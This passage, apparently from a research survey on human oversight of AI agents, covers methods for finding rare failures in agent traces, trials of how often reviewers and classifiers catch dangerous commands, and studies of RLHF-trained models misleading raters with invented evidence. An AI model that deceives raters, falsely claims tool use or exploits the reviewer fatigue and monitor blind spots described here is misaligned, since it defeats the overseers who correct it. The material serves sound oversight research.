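| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |

If a failure occurs in one of every 10,000 traces, a careful reviewer who spends five minutes on each trace needs more than a year of full-time work to be fairly sure of seeing it once. Five minutes is optimistic, because *Insights Generator* describes production traces that run to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A trace of 20,000 tokens is about 15,000 words, which takes about an hour to read.

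A reviewer who overlooks half the failures notices them at a rate of only *p*/2, and so must read twice as many traces. One half is illustrative; controlled experiments have measured real rates. Having a second person reread every trace takes even more reading. If the two overlook failures independently, together they catch three-quarters, so each must read 40,000 traces, for a total of 80,000 readings compared with 60,000 for one reviewer. For discovery, reviewers' time is better spent on new traces than on rereading old ones. Reading more traces won't help if reviewers don't recognise an invented deadline as a fault.

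*Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, gives the example of a filter that keeps advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Fewer than 0.1% of pages contain any, and the filter is right about 95% of the time, so it misses hate speech on about one page in 20,000. A reviewer reading pages at random would find around 1,000 harmless pages wrongly flagged for each page of hate speech the filter missed.

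Teams can shorten the search by reading only the outputs with the lowest model confidence, or only the sessions in which users sound annoyed. But the first method mostly finds errors that the system has already marked as doubtful, and the second, like reading complaints, finds only faults that users noticed.

### Sending reviewers where confident errors concentrate

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) proposed an algorithm that uses each human answer to decide what to ask about next. The paper studied classifiers, which assign each input to a category and give a confidence score. In its example, every dog in the training photos is black and every cat is white or brown. Colour separates the two perfectly, so the classifier may learn colour and ignore noses and whiskers. It would then label a white dog a cat with high confidence.

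The method needs no access to the model's workings or training data. It starts from every input the model assigned to one chosen category, such as "cat", with confidence above a threshold (0.65 in the tests).

The algorithm first sorts these inputs into groups, each with a short description based on the inputs' features. A good group contains inputs with similar features and similar confidence scores, and differs from the other groups on both. Finding the best possible grouping would take too long, so the algorithm gives each description a penalty, which is lower for better groups. It then repeatedly adds the description that covers the most remaining inputs relative to its penalty, until every input has a group.

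The algorithm then has to choose which group the reviewer should check next. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, which involves repeatedly choosing among options with unknown rewards. The reviewer first checks one input from each group. After that, the algorithm picks the group with the highest sum of its average reward so far and a bonus that is larger for groups with few recent checks. Finding a confident error earns 1 point, and each check subtracts up to 0.2 points for the reviewer's time. Checked inputs leave the pool, so a group's reward changes as the reviewer works through it, and the algorithm gives older results less weight. If a group had 100 inputs left after a check and has 50 now, that check counts half as much.

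Lakkaraju and colleagues tested this on film-review sentences, sentences labeled subjective or objective, Amazon reviews, and 25,000 photos of cats and dogs. For the Amazon reviews, they trained on electronics and tested on books. For the other datasets, they left certain kinds of examples out of the training data. They used the datasets' own labels in place of a human reviewer, with a budget large enough to check 20% of the confident predictions.

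The confident errors did concentrate in certain groups. Entropy, which measures how evenly errors are spread across groups, was 32–37% lower than for random groups of the same sizes. With these groups, the bandit algorithm came closer to the best possible choices than the other methods on three datasets, but one of them did slightly better on the Amazon reviews. On the photos, the bandit algorithm checked white chihuahuas until it ran out of them and checked few white cats, which were in the training data.

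In this case, the full method was also better at finding unknown unknowns than anomaly detection, which picked the photos least like the training data. The full method did better even without the training data, which anomaly detection requires.

Grouping tickets reduces the reading needed mainly after a reviewer has found the first case of a fault. Suppose 10,000 tickets fall into 20 equal groups, and a fault affects 20% of one group and none of the others, or 1% of all tickets. Reading 300 tickets at random would turn up about three cases. Reading five from each group would turn up one case on average in 100 tickets, which is no faster than random reading. Reading 200 more from the affected group would then turn up about 40 further cases. Those cases help a team diagnose the fault but do little to help it discover a different one.

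Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, made this objection. On the cat and dog photos, most of the first five errors from an ideal bandit were near-identical tabby cats beside what looked like a cage. They proposed scoring a set of discovered errors by how well it covers the inputs that the model is likely to meet:

score = sum over all inputs of (model's confidence × similarity to the nearest discovered error)

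If confidence is 1 for every input and ten inputs already have a similarity of 0.9 to a known error, finding a near-duplicate that raises this to 0.95 adds only 0.5 to the score. Finding an error in an unexplored area adds 4 if five inputs have a similarity of 0.8 to it. An algorithm designed for this score beat the bandit by 24–46% across the four datasets, which is unsurprising because the bandit pursues a different goal. The new algorithm achieved 61% of what a similar algorithm could if it knew where every error was.

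An agent's trace has no single confidence score, so neither method applies directly. A team could still group traces by request type, tools called and outcome, and use a bandit algorithm to divide reviewers' time among the groups. The refund tickets that ended in store credit would form one group, and a reviewer would soon find the fault. But if a fault depended on something nobody had recorded, such as the customer's age, it might be spread evenly across the groups, and the search would do no better than reading traces at random.

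### Learning blind spots from demonstrations and corrections

Unlike a classifier's answers, an agent's actions affect which situations it encounters next. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) studied agents that train in a simulator and then act in the real world.

A driving agent trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles can't distinguish a street with an ambulance from one without, so on a real road it confidently drives on when it should pull over. An agent has a blind spot when different real situations look the same to it and its action would be unacceptable in at least one of them. More training won't fix this while the agent has no way to perceive ambulances. The aim is to predict blind spots so that the agent can ask a person for help when it encounters one.

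People can supply the evidence by watching the agent work and interrupting unacceptable actions, or by demonstrating the task while the system records where the agent would have acted differently. Both methods produce noisy labels. Nine uneventful drives down a street don't show that the street is safe, because an ambulance may appear on the tenth. Demonstrations add more noise because the agent's choice can differ from the person's and still be acceptable.

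If nine of ten drives were uneventful, a majority vote would mark the street as safe. Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead used the Dawid–Skene algorithm, which estimates the true labels and the reliability of the evidence together. It starts from the average label for each situation and uses these averages to estimate how often safe situations and blind spots each produce an "unacceptable" label. It then reweights the evidence using those rates and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Where the person judged the agent's own actions, the researchers set the rate of "unacceptable" labels for safe situations to zero, so one interruption is enough to mark a blind spot.

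The researchers then trained a model on the aggregated labels to predict blind spots in situations the agent hasn't encountered. Blind spots are rare, and if they make up 1% of situations, a model that labels everything safe is right 99% of the time. The researchers therefore oversampled blind spots until both classes were equally common in the training data. Oversampling makes the model predict too many blind spots, so they calibrated it on held-out data, choosing a cutoff that flagged blind spots at their original rate.

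The method was tested on two simple video games, with a program standing in for the human reviewer. In one, the agent catches falling fruit but can't tell good fruit from bad. The method predicted the agent's blind spots in unseen situations almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.99, when the reviewer judged situations chosen at random and accepted only the best action. (F1 is high only if a model finds most blind spots and raises few false alarms.) But people don't give feedback on random situations. When the reviewer gave corrections or demonstrations instead, the score fell to about 0.46. With a more lenient reviewer, it was 0.52 for corrections and 0.27 or less for demonstrations.

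Demonstrations miss an agent's blind spots because a skilled player stays out of trouble. The player moves away from bad fruit early, so the record has no examples of standing beneath it. Corrections can reveal these blind spots because people give them in the situations the agent actually reaches.

The other game was a version of Flappy Bird, in which the agent flies a bird between pipes and can't see what the pipes are made of. With the lenient reviewer, the results were:

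| How the agent decides when to ask for help | Reward | How often it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | −316 | 0% |
| Learns from demonstrations, counting every difference as a warning | −186 | 23% |
| Learns from demonstrations after the reviewer clears harmless differences | −373 | 5% |
| Learns from corrections | −125 | 14% |
| Always asks | 13 | 100% |

When the reviewer cleared the harmless differences, the agent did worse than if it had never asked for help, because those early differences had been prompting it to ask before it reached danger. Corrections removed about 60% of the loss, with the agent calling on the reviewer for only 14% of decisions, but it still did far worse than when it always asked.

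Users of deployed agents supply both corrections and demonstrations. A programmer who stops a coding agent midway is correcting it, and one who discards its work and writes the code by hand is giving a demonstration. The simulated reviewer watched constantly, but real users may not. Because the method treats the absence of an interruption as approval, it would mark every mistake they missed as acceptable.

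### Paying people to find confident errors

Attenberg and colleagues ran a contest in which workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, submitted web pages they expected a classifier to get wrong. Workers earned one cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each real error. Trusted judges decided which errors were real.

The first version worked poorly because workers waited up to a few hours to learn whether they had won. The designers added instant feedback from the classifier, and workers responded by submitting harmless pages that it had flagged, which were much easier to find than the hate speech it had missed. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The designers then made the two types of error separate tasks and tied payment to the classifier's confidence, so that the most confident mistakes earned the most.

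For comparison, other reviewers followed the standard procedure of checking a random sample spread evenly across confidence levels. The hate-speech classifier was wrong on 9% of the sampled pages and 27% of the contest submissions. A classifier that detected adult content was wrong on 16% of the sampled pages and over 25% of the submissions. In a quarter of the errors found through the contest, the classifier had labeled an objectionable page harmless with 100% confidence.

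Attenberg and colleagues trained a new model on some of the contest's errors, and it classified the rest well, so the errors must have had patterns in common. The same model did poorly on errors from the random sample, and a model trained on the random sample did poorly on those from the contest. A team that runs only one of these searches will probably miss errors that the other would find.

The 27% depends on how well the workers guessed where the classifier would fail, so it isn't a failure rate for live use.

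*Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a 2020 public contest that rewarded people for finding images that leading models misclassified. In *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, an algorithm approximates a model's confident predictions with readable rules, and each worker then gets a rule to challenge. A contest for agents could use the automatic metric in place of the confidence score. For example, the shop could give testers a copy of its refund agent and pay them for every conversation that passes the accuracy metric but that a human judge rejects.

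### Writing tests with a language model

Language models write test cases faster than people do, but many of their tests are invalid. AdaTest, the tool introduced in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022), therefore has a language model write tests and a person check them. The person starts with a few tests on one topic, each with an input and an expected result. The model uses about seven of these as examples to write 25 to 150 more. AdaTest runs the new tests on the system under test and lists the most likely failures first. The person keeps the valid tests, which serve as examples for the next round.

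The rounds can lead from tests that pass to tests that fail. One tester checked how a commercial model handled negative opinions, starting with "This is not good". The model correctly gave this no chance of being positive. A few rounds later the tester reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", and the model was 94% confident that this was positive.

Ten people with experience in machine learning found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, an earlier tool that builds tests from templates. Separately, 24 people with no technical background looked for harmless political statements that a toxicity filter wrongly marked as toxic. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as when they wrote statements themselves and saw the filter's score as they typed. They always worked without AdaTest first, so practice may account for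 part of the gain. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice contributed no more than a factor of 2.5.

Half of these testers were progressives and half were conservatives, and each wrote statements for both sides. Raters judged statements written for their own side, and they were about twice as likely to say they might post one themselves when the tester shared their politics, so better tools did not make people good at imagining what other users would say.

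Fixing one failure can introduce others, so a repaired model needs to be searched for failures again. A software team used AdaTest on a model that identifies tasks in emails, and taught the model that "the experiment will be run next week" is a task. The model then started marking statements such as "the event will be attended by the dean" as tasks. The next round of testing exposed this fault.

AdaTest helps most once somebody has picked a topic. A later version, in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), shows the topics as a tree and suggests new ones in a separate panel. In its worked example, an auditor looking at professions gets to sanitation work, where the model fails four of six tests because it treats the jobs as negative. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) extended the approach to images, and users found nearly twice as many failures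 as with a similar tool that did not adapt to earlier results.

These tools test a single input and a single output. Testing the refund agent requires a simulated customer and an order database, and the fault may not appear until the third offer, so each round would take longer and cost more.

### Searching a whole collection of traces

Some faults leave no sign in an agent's final answer. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) gives examples such as an agent that claims to have used a tool it never called, or that calls the right tools in the wrong order. Reviewers have to find these faults in the trace, and several recent tools help. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, uses language models to summarise, group and search traces for a human reader. *Transect* (2026) puts labelled activities, recorded events and token use on one timeline and lets a reviewer open the original transcript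 at the relevant turn.

*Insights Generator* uses language models both to propose faults and to count them. Models called Scouts read a sample of traces and suggest patterns, then models called Investigators each test one suggestion against every trace. On a set of expert-level exam questions, the system examined 112 traces in which an agent had used Python and answered wrongly. In 94 of them, the code ran without errors but modelled the problem incorrectly, so a search for error messages would have missed them.

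Investigators test only what the Scouts suggest, so the chance of finding a rare failure is still limited by the chance that it appears in a random sample. A sample of 50 traces has about a 5% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 1,000 traces.

To test whether the reports were useful, the developers gave 12 engineers 90 minutes each to improve an agent that edits spreadsheets. The six engineers who received an Insights Generator report raised the agent's pass rate on test tasks from 27% to 57% on average, and the six who received a report from a simpler system raised it to 43%. On longer professional tasks, with eight engineers per group, scores barely changed from the original 19.4%, reaching 20.5% with the Insights Generator report and 18.4% with the other. Everyone in a group read the same report, so the difference between groups could partly reflect one unusually good or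 bad report.

Ratings of the findings themselves were less informative. Twelve experts scored 23 findings from the two systems, and their agreement was only 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two systems' average scores were almost identical. Reports cost about $44 each for two sets of shorter traces and $174 for the longest, which is cheap compared with hundreds of hours of reading. But all the traces came from benchmark tasks, where a score showed which attempts had failed, and a live agent's traces often have no such label.

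### Estimating what reviewers have not found

Two reviewers who read the same traces separately can use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many failures remain. Say Ana finds 20 failures and Ben finds 15, with 10 in common. Ben caught 10 of Ana's 20, so he seems to catch about half of all failures. His 15 would then be half the total, which makes 30. Between them they have found 25 different failures, so about five remain in those traces. In general:

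estimated total = (Ana's failures × Ben's failures) / failures in common

Biologists use the same calculation, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of an animal population by marking some animals and seeing how many of them turn up in a second catch. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, its use in software inspection began in 1992. The estimate is rough with numbers this small. It would be 37.5 if Ana and Ben had 8 failures in common, and 25 if they had 12.

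The calculation assumes that Ben is as likely to catch a failure that Ana missed as one that she found. Usually he isn't, because failures that are hard for Ana to spot tend to be hard for Ben too. Suppose there are 60 failures, 20 obvious and 40 subtle, and each reviewer catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each then finds 22 on average, with 16.6 in common, so the estimate is 22 × 22 / 16.6, or about 29, less than half the true number. A failure that neither would ever recognise has no effect on the estimate. The estimate can also be too high if Ana looks mainly for policy breaches and Ben for rudeness, because they will find few of the same failures.

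Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, compared capture-recapture estimates with the known number of defects in software requirements documents. NASA professionals had inspected the documents, two of which contained 29 and 27 defects. The estimates tended to be too low. No formula was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. For larger groups, the researchers recommend one that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model* (2006) addresses the assumption that inspectors work independently.

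When reviewers tend to miss the same failures, an estimate of how many they all missed can be wrong without any sign of it. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used several incomplete logs of an AI agent's actions in place of reviewers to estimate how many actions none of the logs had recorded. In trials where the logging software actually failed, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, after Theodoro had excluded 23 others because of integrity problems. In simulations where the rate of lost records was raised by a fifth for actions that one of the logs could never record, the share of intervals containing the true number fell from about 95% to 19%, yet the intervals hardly widened. Two automated judges running on the same model could mislead a team in the same way, by agreeing on the obvious faults and missing the same subtle ones.

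Planting known faults among the traces gives another estimate of the total number of faults. If a reviewer finds 8 of 10 planted faults along with 20 real ones, the 80% catch rate suggests 25 real faults in total. Briand and colleagues report an old objection that planted faults are much easier to find than real ones. If the reviewer catches only 40% of the real faults, there are 50 in total, and the reviewer missed 30.

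## Controlled experiments on what human reviewers catch and miss

How much reviewers miss varies widely with review conditions. Software maintainers who read an agent's code closely have found faults that automated tests missed, but people reviewing an agent's commands one after another have approved most of the dangerous ones.

### Code that passes its tests

Automated tests run a program on chosen inputs and check the results. They are easy to repeat, but they don't check whether other programmers can read and maintain the code. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared test results with full human review.

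METR's *Research Update* (2025) used 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same tasks without seeing the developers' tests. Its code passed all the tests in 38% of attempts, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's researchers then read 15 of the submissions and judged that none was ready to merge, meaning to add to the project's main code. They recorded five kinds of fault:

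| Fault | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Code hard to read or maintain, or similar | 64% | 50% |

Every submission had at least three of these faults. Passing the tests seems to be little guide to whether a submission has any of the last four faults, though only four submissions passed, which is too few to be sure. METR estimated that those four submissions would take an average of 26 minutes each to repair, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for a typical task. These estimates are rough because the people making them did not maintain the projects. Both projects also have stricter standards than most software.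 None of the 15 submissions was mergeable, but with a sample this small, the true rate could be as high as 18%.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes that five AI models had written for 95 tasks. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports and feature requests. All but 31 changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which had been the most common fault in the earlier study's passing submissions.

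The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, so expert reviewers can disagree even about work that already passed review. They rated the average human change as 90% of the way to being acceptable, so most of the disagreement was over finishing touches. METR adjusted for this disagreement by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scores 50%.

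On this adjusted scale, the models scored 24 points higher on the tests than in the maintainers' reviews. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. The adjustment is uncertain because the 68% human rate comes from 47 changes and has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's error bars don't include. The model in the example would score 62% if the true human rate were 55%, and 42% if it were 81%. Two of the three projects had only one reviewer each, so personal taste also affects the results, but the gap appeared in all three.

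The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes passed the tests but broke other code or did not fix the reported problem. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. These reasons showed progress that the acceptance rate did not. The rate hardly rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many changes that would once have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality.

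Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests written to check one particular change may reject other valid solutions. METR checked for this by showing maintainers the 31 changes, across 27 tasks, that had failed the tests. The tests had wrongly rejected a valid change on only one task.

Each model had a single attempt with no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do, and newer models may well have narrowed it. The result still shows that people who know a codebase catch a lot that its tests miss. Neither study can show how much the reviewers missed, because nobody planted faults for them to find.

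### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Coding agents often ask the user's permission before running a command. Although this is approval rather than feedback after the event, it shows how making the same decision repeatedly affects a person's attention.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a trial with 1,053 paid professional testers recruited by a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Approving the prompt did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

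Of the 1,053 testers, 143 blocked the command, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, an automated judge that decides whether a proposed action may run. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other two numbers below follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
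|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding a tester to the classifier would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943. Testers stopped 15% of the commands the classifier stopped, but 5% of those it let through. Some commands were presumably harder for both to recognise, and this kind of correlation makes capture–recapture estimates too low.

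Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. The obvious explanation is approval fatigue, where people stop paying attention to what they approve, but testers who got through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't report whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was random. Fatigue also accounts for only a small part of the failure. If testers had blocked 17% throughout, they would have stopped about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143.

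The artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers had none of their own files at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer working on a real project, but people who know they are being evaluated often take more care. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, which gives a good estimate for the group but almost no information about any one person. Anthropic also had a product to justify, since in the same announcement it made the classifier the default way of approving actions for most of its subscribers. The comparison was with people clicking through prompts during other work, which is a much lower standard than a trained reviewer looking for danger.

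The trial's biggest gap is that Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier or the testers blocked. This matters because a classifier that blocked everything would also have stopped 100% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in internal use, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from employees' sessions and missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions. The second sample is small and includes only actions that an employee or a later check had noticed, so the true miss rate could be higher.

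Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and a classifier stops 89% of the dangerous commands and 0.4% of the harmless ones. In 10,000 commands, it would correctly stop about 9 and wrongly stop about 40. A person reviewing the stopped commands would read 49 instead of 10,000, and might well do better than Anthropic's testers because about one in five of those would be dangerous.

In normal use, according to Anthropic, people approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the 97% doesn't prove that users are careless. The rejected plans show that the same users do push back on some things. Users can reject a plan because it isn't what they wanted, but judging a command requires knowing something about what it will do. This is a good reason to ask people about goals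 and plans and to leave more of the routine commands to automated checks.

Many users have stopped reviewing commands. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began in the bypass mode. Without an automated check, these users' commands would often run unchecked.

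Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. A language model graded the severity. This is weaker evidence than the trial because users chose their own mode, and people who approve actions by hand may be doing riskier work. The earlier post described switching to the classifier as "arguably a regression" for somebody who approves every action carefully. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

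### Answers trained to win approval

The commands in Anthropic's trial were not disguised to look safe. Work from a model trained on human judgements may be harder to assess, because the training rewards whatever persuades people.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people judge the output of two small models that are now long out of date. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs. Thirty-five raters had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The raters earned more when they were right, and did not know whether the model they were judging had been through RLHF.

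The training reward only approximated human approval. For the questions, it came from a reward model trained either on people's judgements of similar answers or on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, the model was rewarded when its program passed the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Raters' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
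|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

After the model was trained, raters' approval of its work rose by between 6 and 14 points, but the work was barely more correct. With the task-specific reward, raters did worse than chance. The trained model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. This was hard to catch because raters had only three minutes, and a typical passage of about 5,000 tokens takes around 15 minutes to read.

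Later work has weakened the conclusion that ordinary training causes this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the training code. It had cut the passages so short that in 86–88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model was not given the passages, so training could reward answers only for being convincing, not for being correct. This is an extreme form of the partial view that Lang and colleagues analyse.

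Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the full passages and a newer model, Llama 3.1, which could reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness. When they cut the passages again, the model learned almost nothing useful, but unlike in the original setup, its accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. They reran only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the human ratings.

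Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. They say that cutting long inputs is common in training software, and that they withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate people with no time to check a long source. The second point matters for deployed agents, whose reviewers may read a final message without opening the tool results behind it. But withholding the passages also narrows the finding, which shows that raters were misled by models whose training reward could not depend on the truth.

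*Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined wording rather than whether answers were right or wrong. After a model was trained on feedback, more than 80% of its responses earned the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace test set, its responses also contained more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. This supports the idea that satisfaction can rise while honesty falls, but it doesn't measure how many of the misleading statements a careful reviewer would catch.

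### Whether overseeing agents wears down the overseer

Anthropic's testers blocked fewer commands as a single session went on. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the damage can last longer, because overseeing agents erodes the skills that oversight requires, and careless approvals may then return to the agent as training data. The evidence that skills erode is much stronger than the evidence that careless approvals end up in training data.

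Its first premise is that oversight is demanding. Users have to pursue their own task while following the agent's plan, checking its work and foreseeing the consequences of each action. The agent also produces material faster than anyone can read it. Anthropic's trial directly supports the premise, since most testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

The next premise is that people who hand work to a machine lose the skill to do it. Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a system does, the less practice its operator gets, which leaves the operator least prepared for the rare case that needs a person. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that link long-term use of AI to lost skills, weaker critical thinking and lower vigilance. They also cite an early finding of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The essay study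 didn't test oversight, and some of the other evidence is self-reported. Anthropic's trial isn't evidence of lasting skill loss, because a tester who grows careless after 50 prompts may recover by the next morning. A direct test would follow reviewers for months and compare how many planted faults they find with how many are found by similar people who kept doing the work themselves.

Mitchell and colleagues then argue that overseers come to rely on shortcuts. They cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. METR's results show how risky it is to rely on tests in this way. But these shortcuts don't prove that developers have lost skills, because a busy developer who is as skilled as ever might take them to save time.

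The argument also depends on developers treating approvals as a sign of good work. Some do; Cursor, for example, rewards accepted suggestions.

The last premise is that training on careless approvals produces agents that encourage more carelessness. Mitchell and colleagues describe this only as a potential feedback loop and do not measure it. Their evidence is indirect, such as research in which users preferred sycophantic models to less sycophantic ones and trusted them more.

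Careless approval alone wouldn't create the loop. Suppose an alert reviewer approves 95% of good plans and 20% of bad ones, while a tired reviewer approves 99% and 90%. The gap shrinks from 75 points to 9, so the agent learns much more slowly, but it is still rewarded more for good plans than for bad ones. Training will favour bad plans only if something else about them leads reviewers to approve them more often. This would happen if, for example, tired reviewers approved 97% of bad plans with a smooth summary and 85% of good plans with a long list of warnings. To find out whether the loop exists, a developer would need to measure whether tired reviewers favour a particular style, as well as whether they approve more plans.

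One of the three objections that Mitchell and colleagues discuss is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something to read, whereas an agent takes actions that somebody has to authorise, and that agents are improving too fast for people to adjust. This reply shows that agents are harder to judge than search results, but not that people can't learn to judge them. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they point out that a tired person may not read an explanation and that explanations can increase misplaced trust.

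The third objection is that better-trained agents will need less oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on preferences relies on judgements they consider unreliable. Anthropic's classifier suggests that a separate automated check might instead replace much of the routine oversight. That would relieve fatigue, but it could make skill loss worse, because people would see only unusual cases and get little practice with ordinary ones.

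### Aids for reviewers

A critique written by a language model may help reviewers by listing suspected faults for them to check. Checking a specific claim, such as "the policy contains no deadline", is easier than searching a whole trace. The benefit depends on whether reviewers keep looking for faults the critique doesn't list.

Suppose a reviewer working alone finds 50 of 100 faults. A critique lists 70 of them, and she confirms 90% of those, or 63. If she searches the rest of the work as carefully as before, she also finds half of the remaining 30, for a total of 78. Suppose instead that a weaker critique lists only 40 faults. She confirms 36, and if she trusts the critique and stops there, she finds fewer than the 50 she found alone. A fair trial of critiques would therefore plant both faults that the critique identifies and faults that it misses, and would count how often reviewers accept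 nonexistent faults reported by the critique.

The agent's own explanation is a riskier aid. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from what its classifier reads, so that they cannot lead it to a bad decision. Anthropic also removes tool results, and in its tests, putting both back made the classifier worse at judging real dangerous actions. Human reviewers usually need the tool results, but they could put off reading the agent's explanation. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, which stops it from anchoring their judgement.

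Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to check whether the overseer still notices them. Anthropic's trial did this once per person, which is too little to assess an individual. With 20 planted errors, a reviewer who catches 17% of errors would miss all 20 about 2% of the time, while one who catches 5% would miss them all 36% of the time. Employers could use the results to decide when someone needs a break or more training, but also to rank staff. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

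### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include safety components of regulated products and certain systems used in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The refund agent and most coding assistants probably fall outside this category.

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

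- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop

Anthropic's testers could refuse any command, but 86% of them approved the dangerous one. The power to override a system is therefore not enough to make oversight effective. Article 14 requires effective oversight but sets no measure of it, such as the share of planted errors that overseers must catch.

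Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) also point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the provider, which builds the system, must make overseers aware of automation bias, even though some causes of the bias lie with the deployer, the organisation that uses it. For example, a provider might include a clear warning while the deployer expects each employee to process hundreds of decisions a day. Article 26(2) separately requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary skills and competence.

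Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that automation bias would be easy to prove, because many decisions have no known right answer. Planted errors would partly solve this problem, since the organisation running the test knows the right answer in advance. Anthropic's testers weren't told what the trial was measuring, so their results don't show whether warning reviewers about the bias improves their performance.

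For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. If two people each had a 13.6% chance of stopping an error, and their mistakes were independent, together they would stop 25% of errors. They would stop fewer if they found the same cases difficult. Checking a face is a very different task from approving a command, so the real figures could be much higher, but a second inattentive reviewer still leaves most errors in place.

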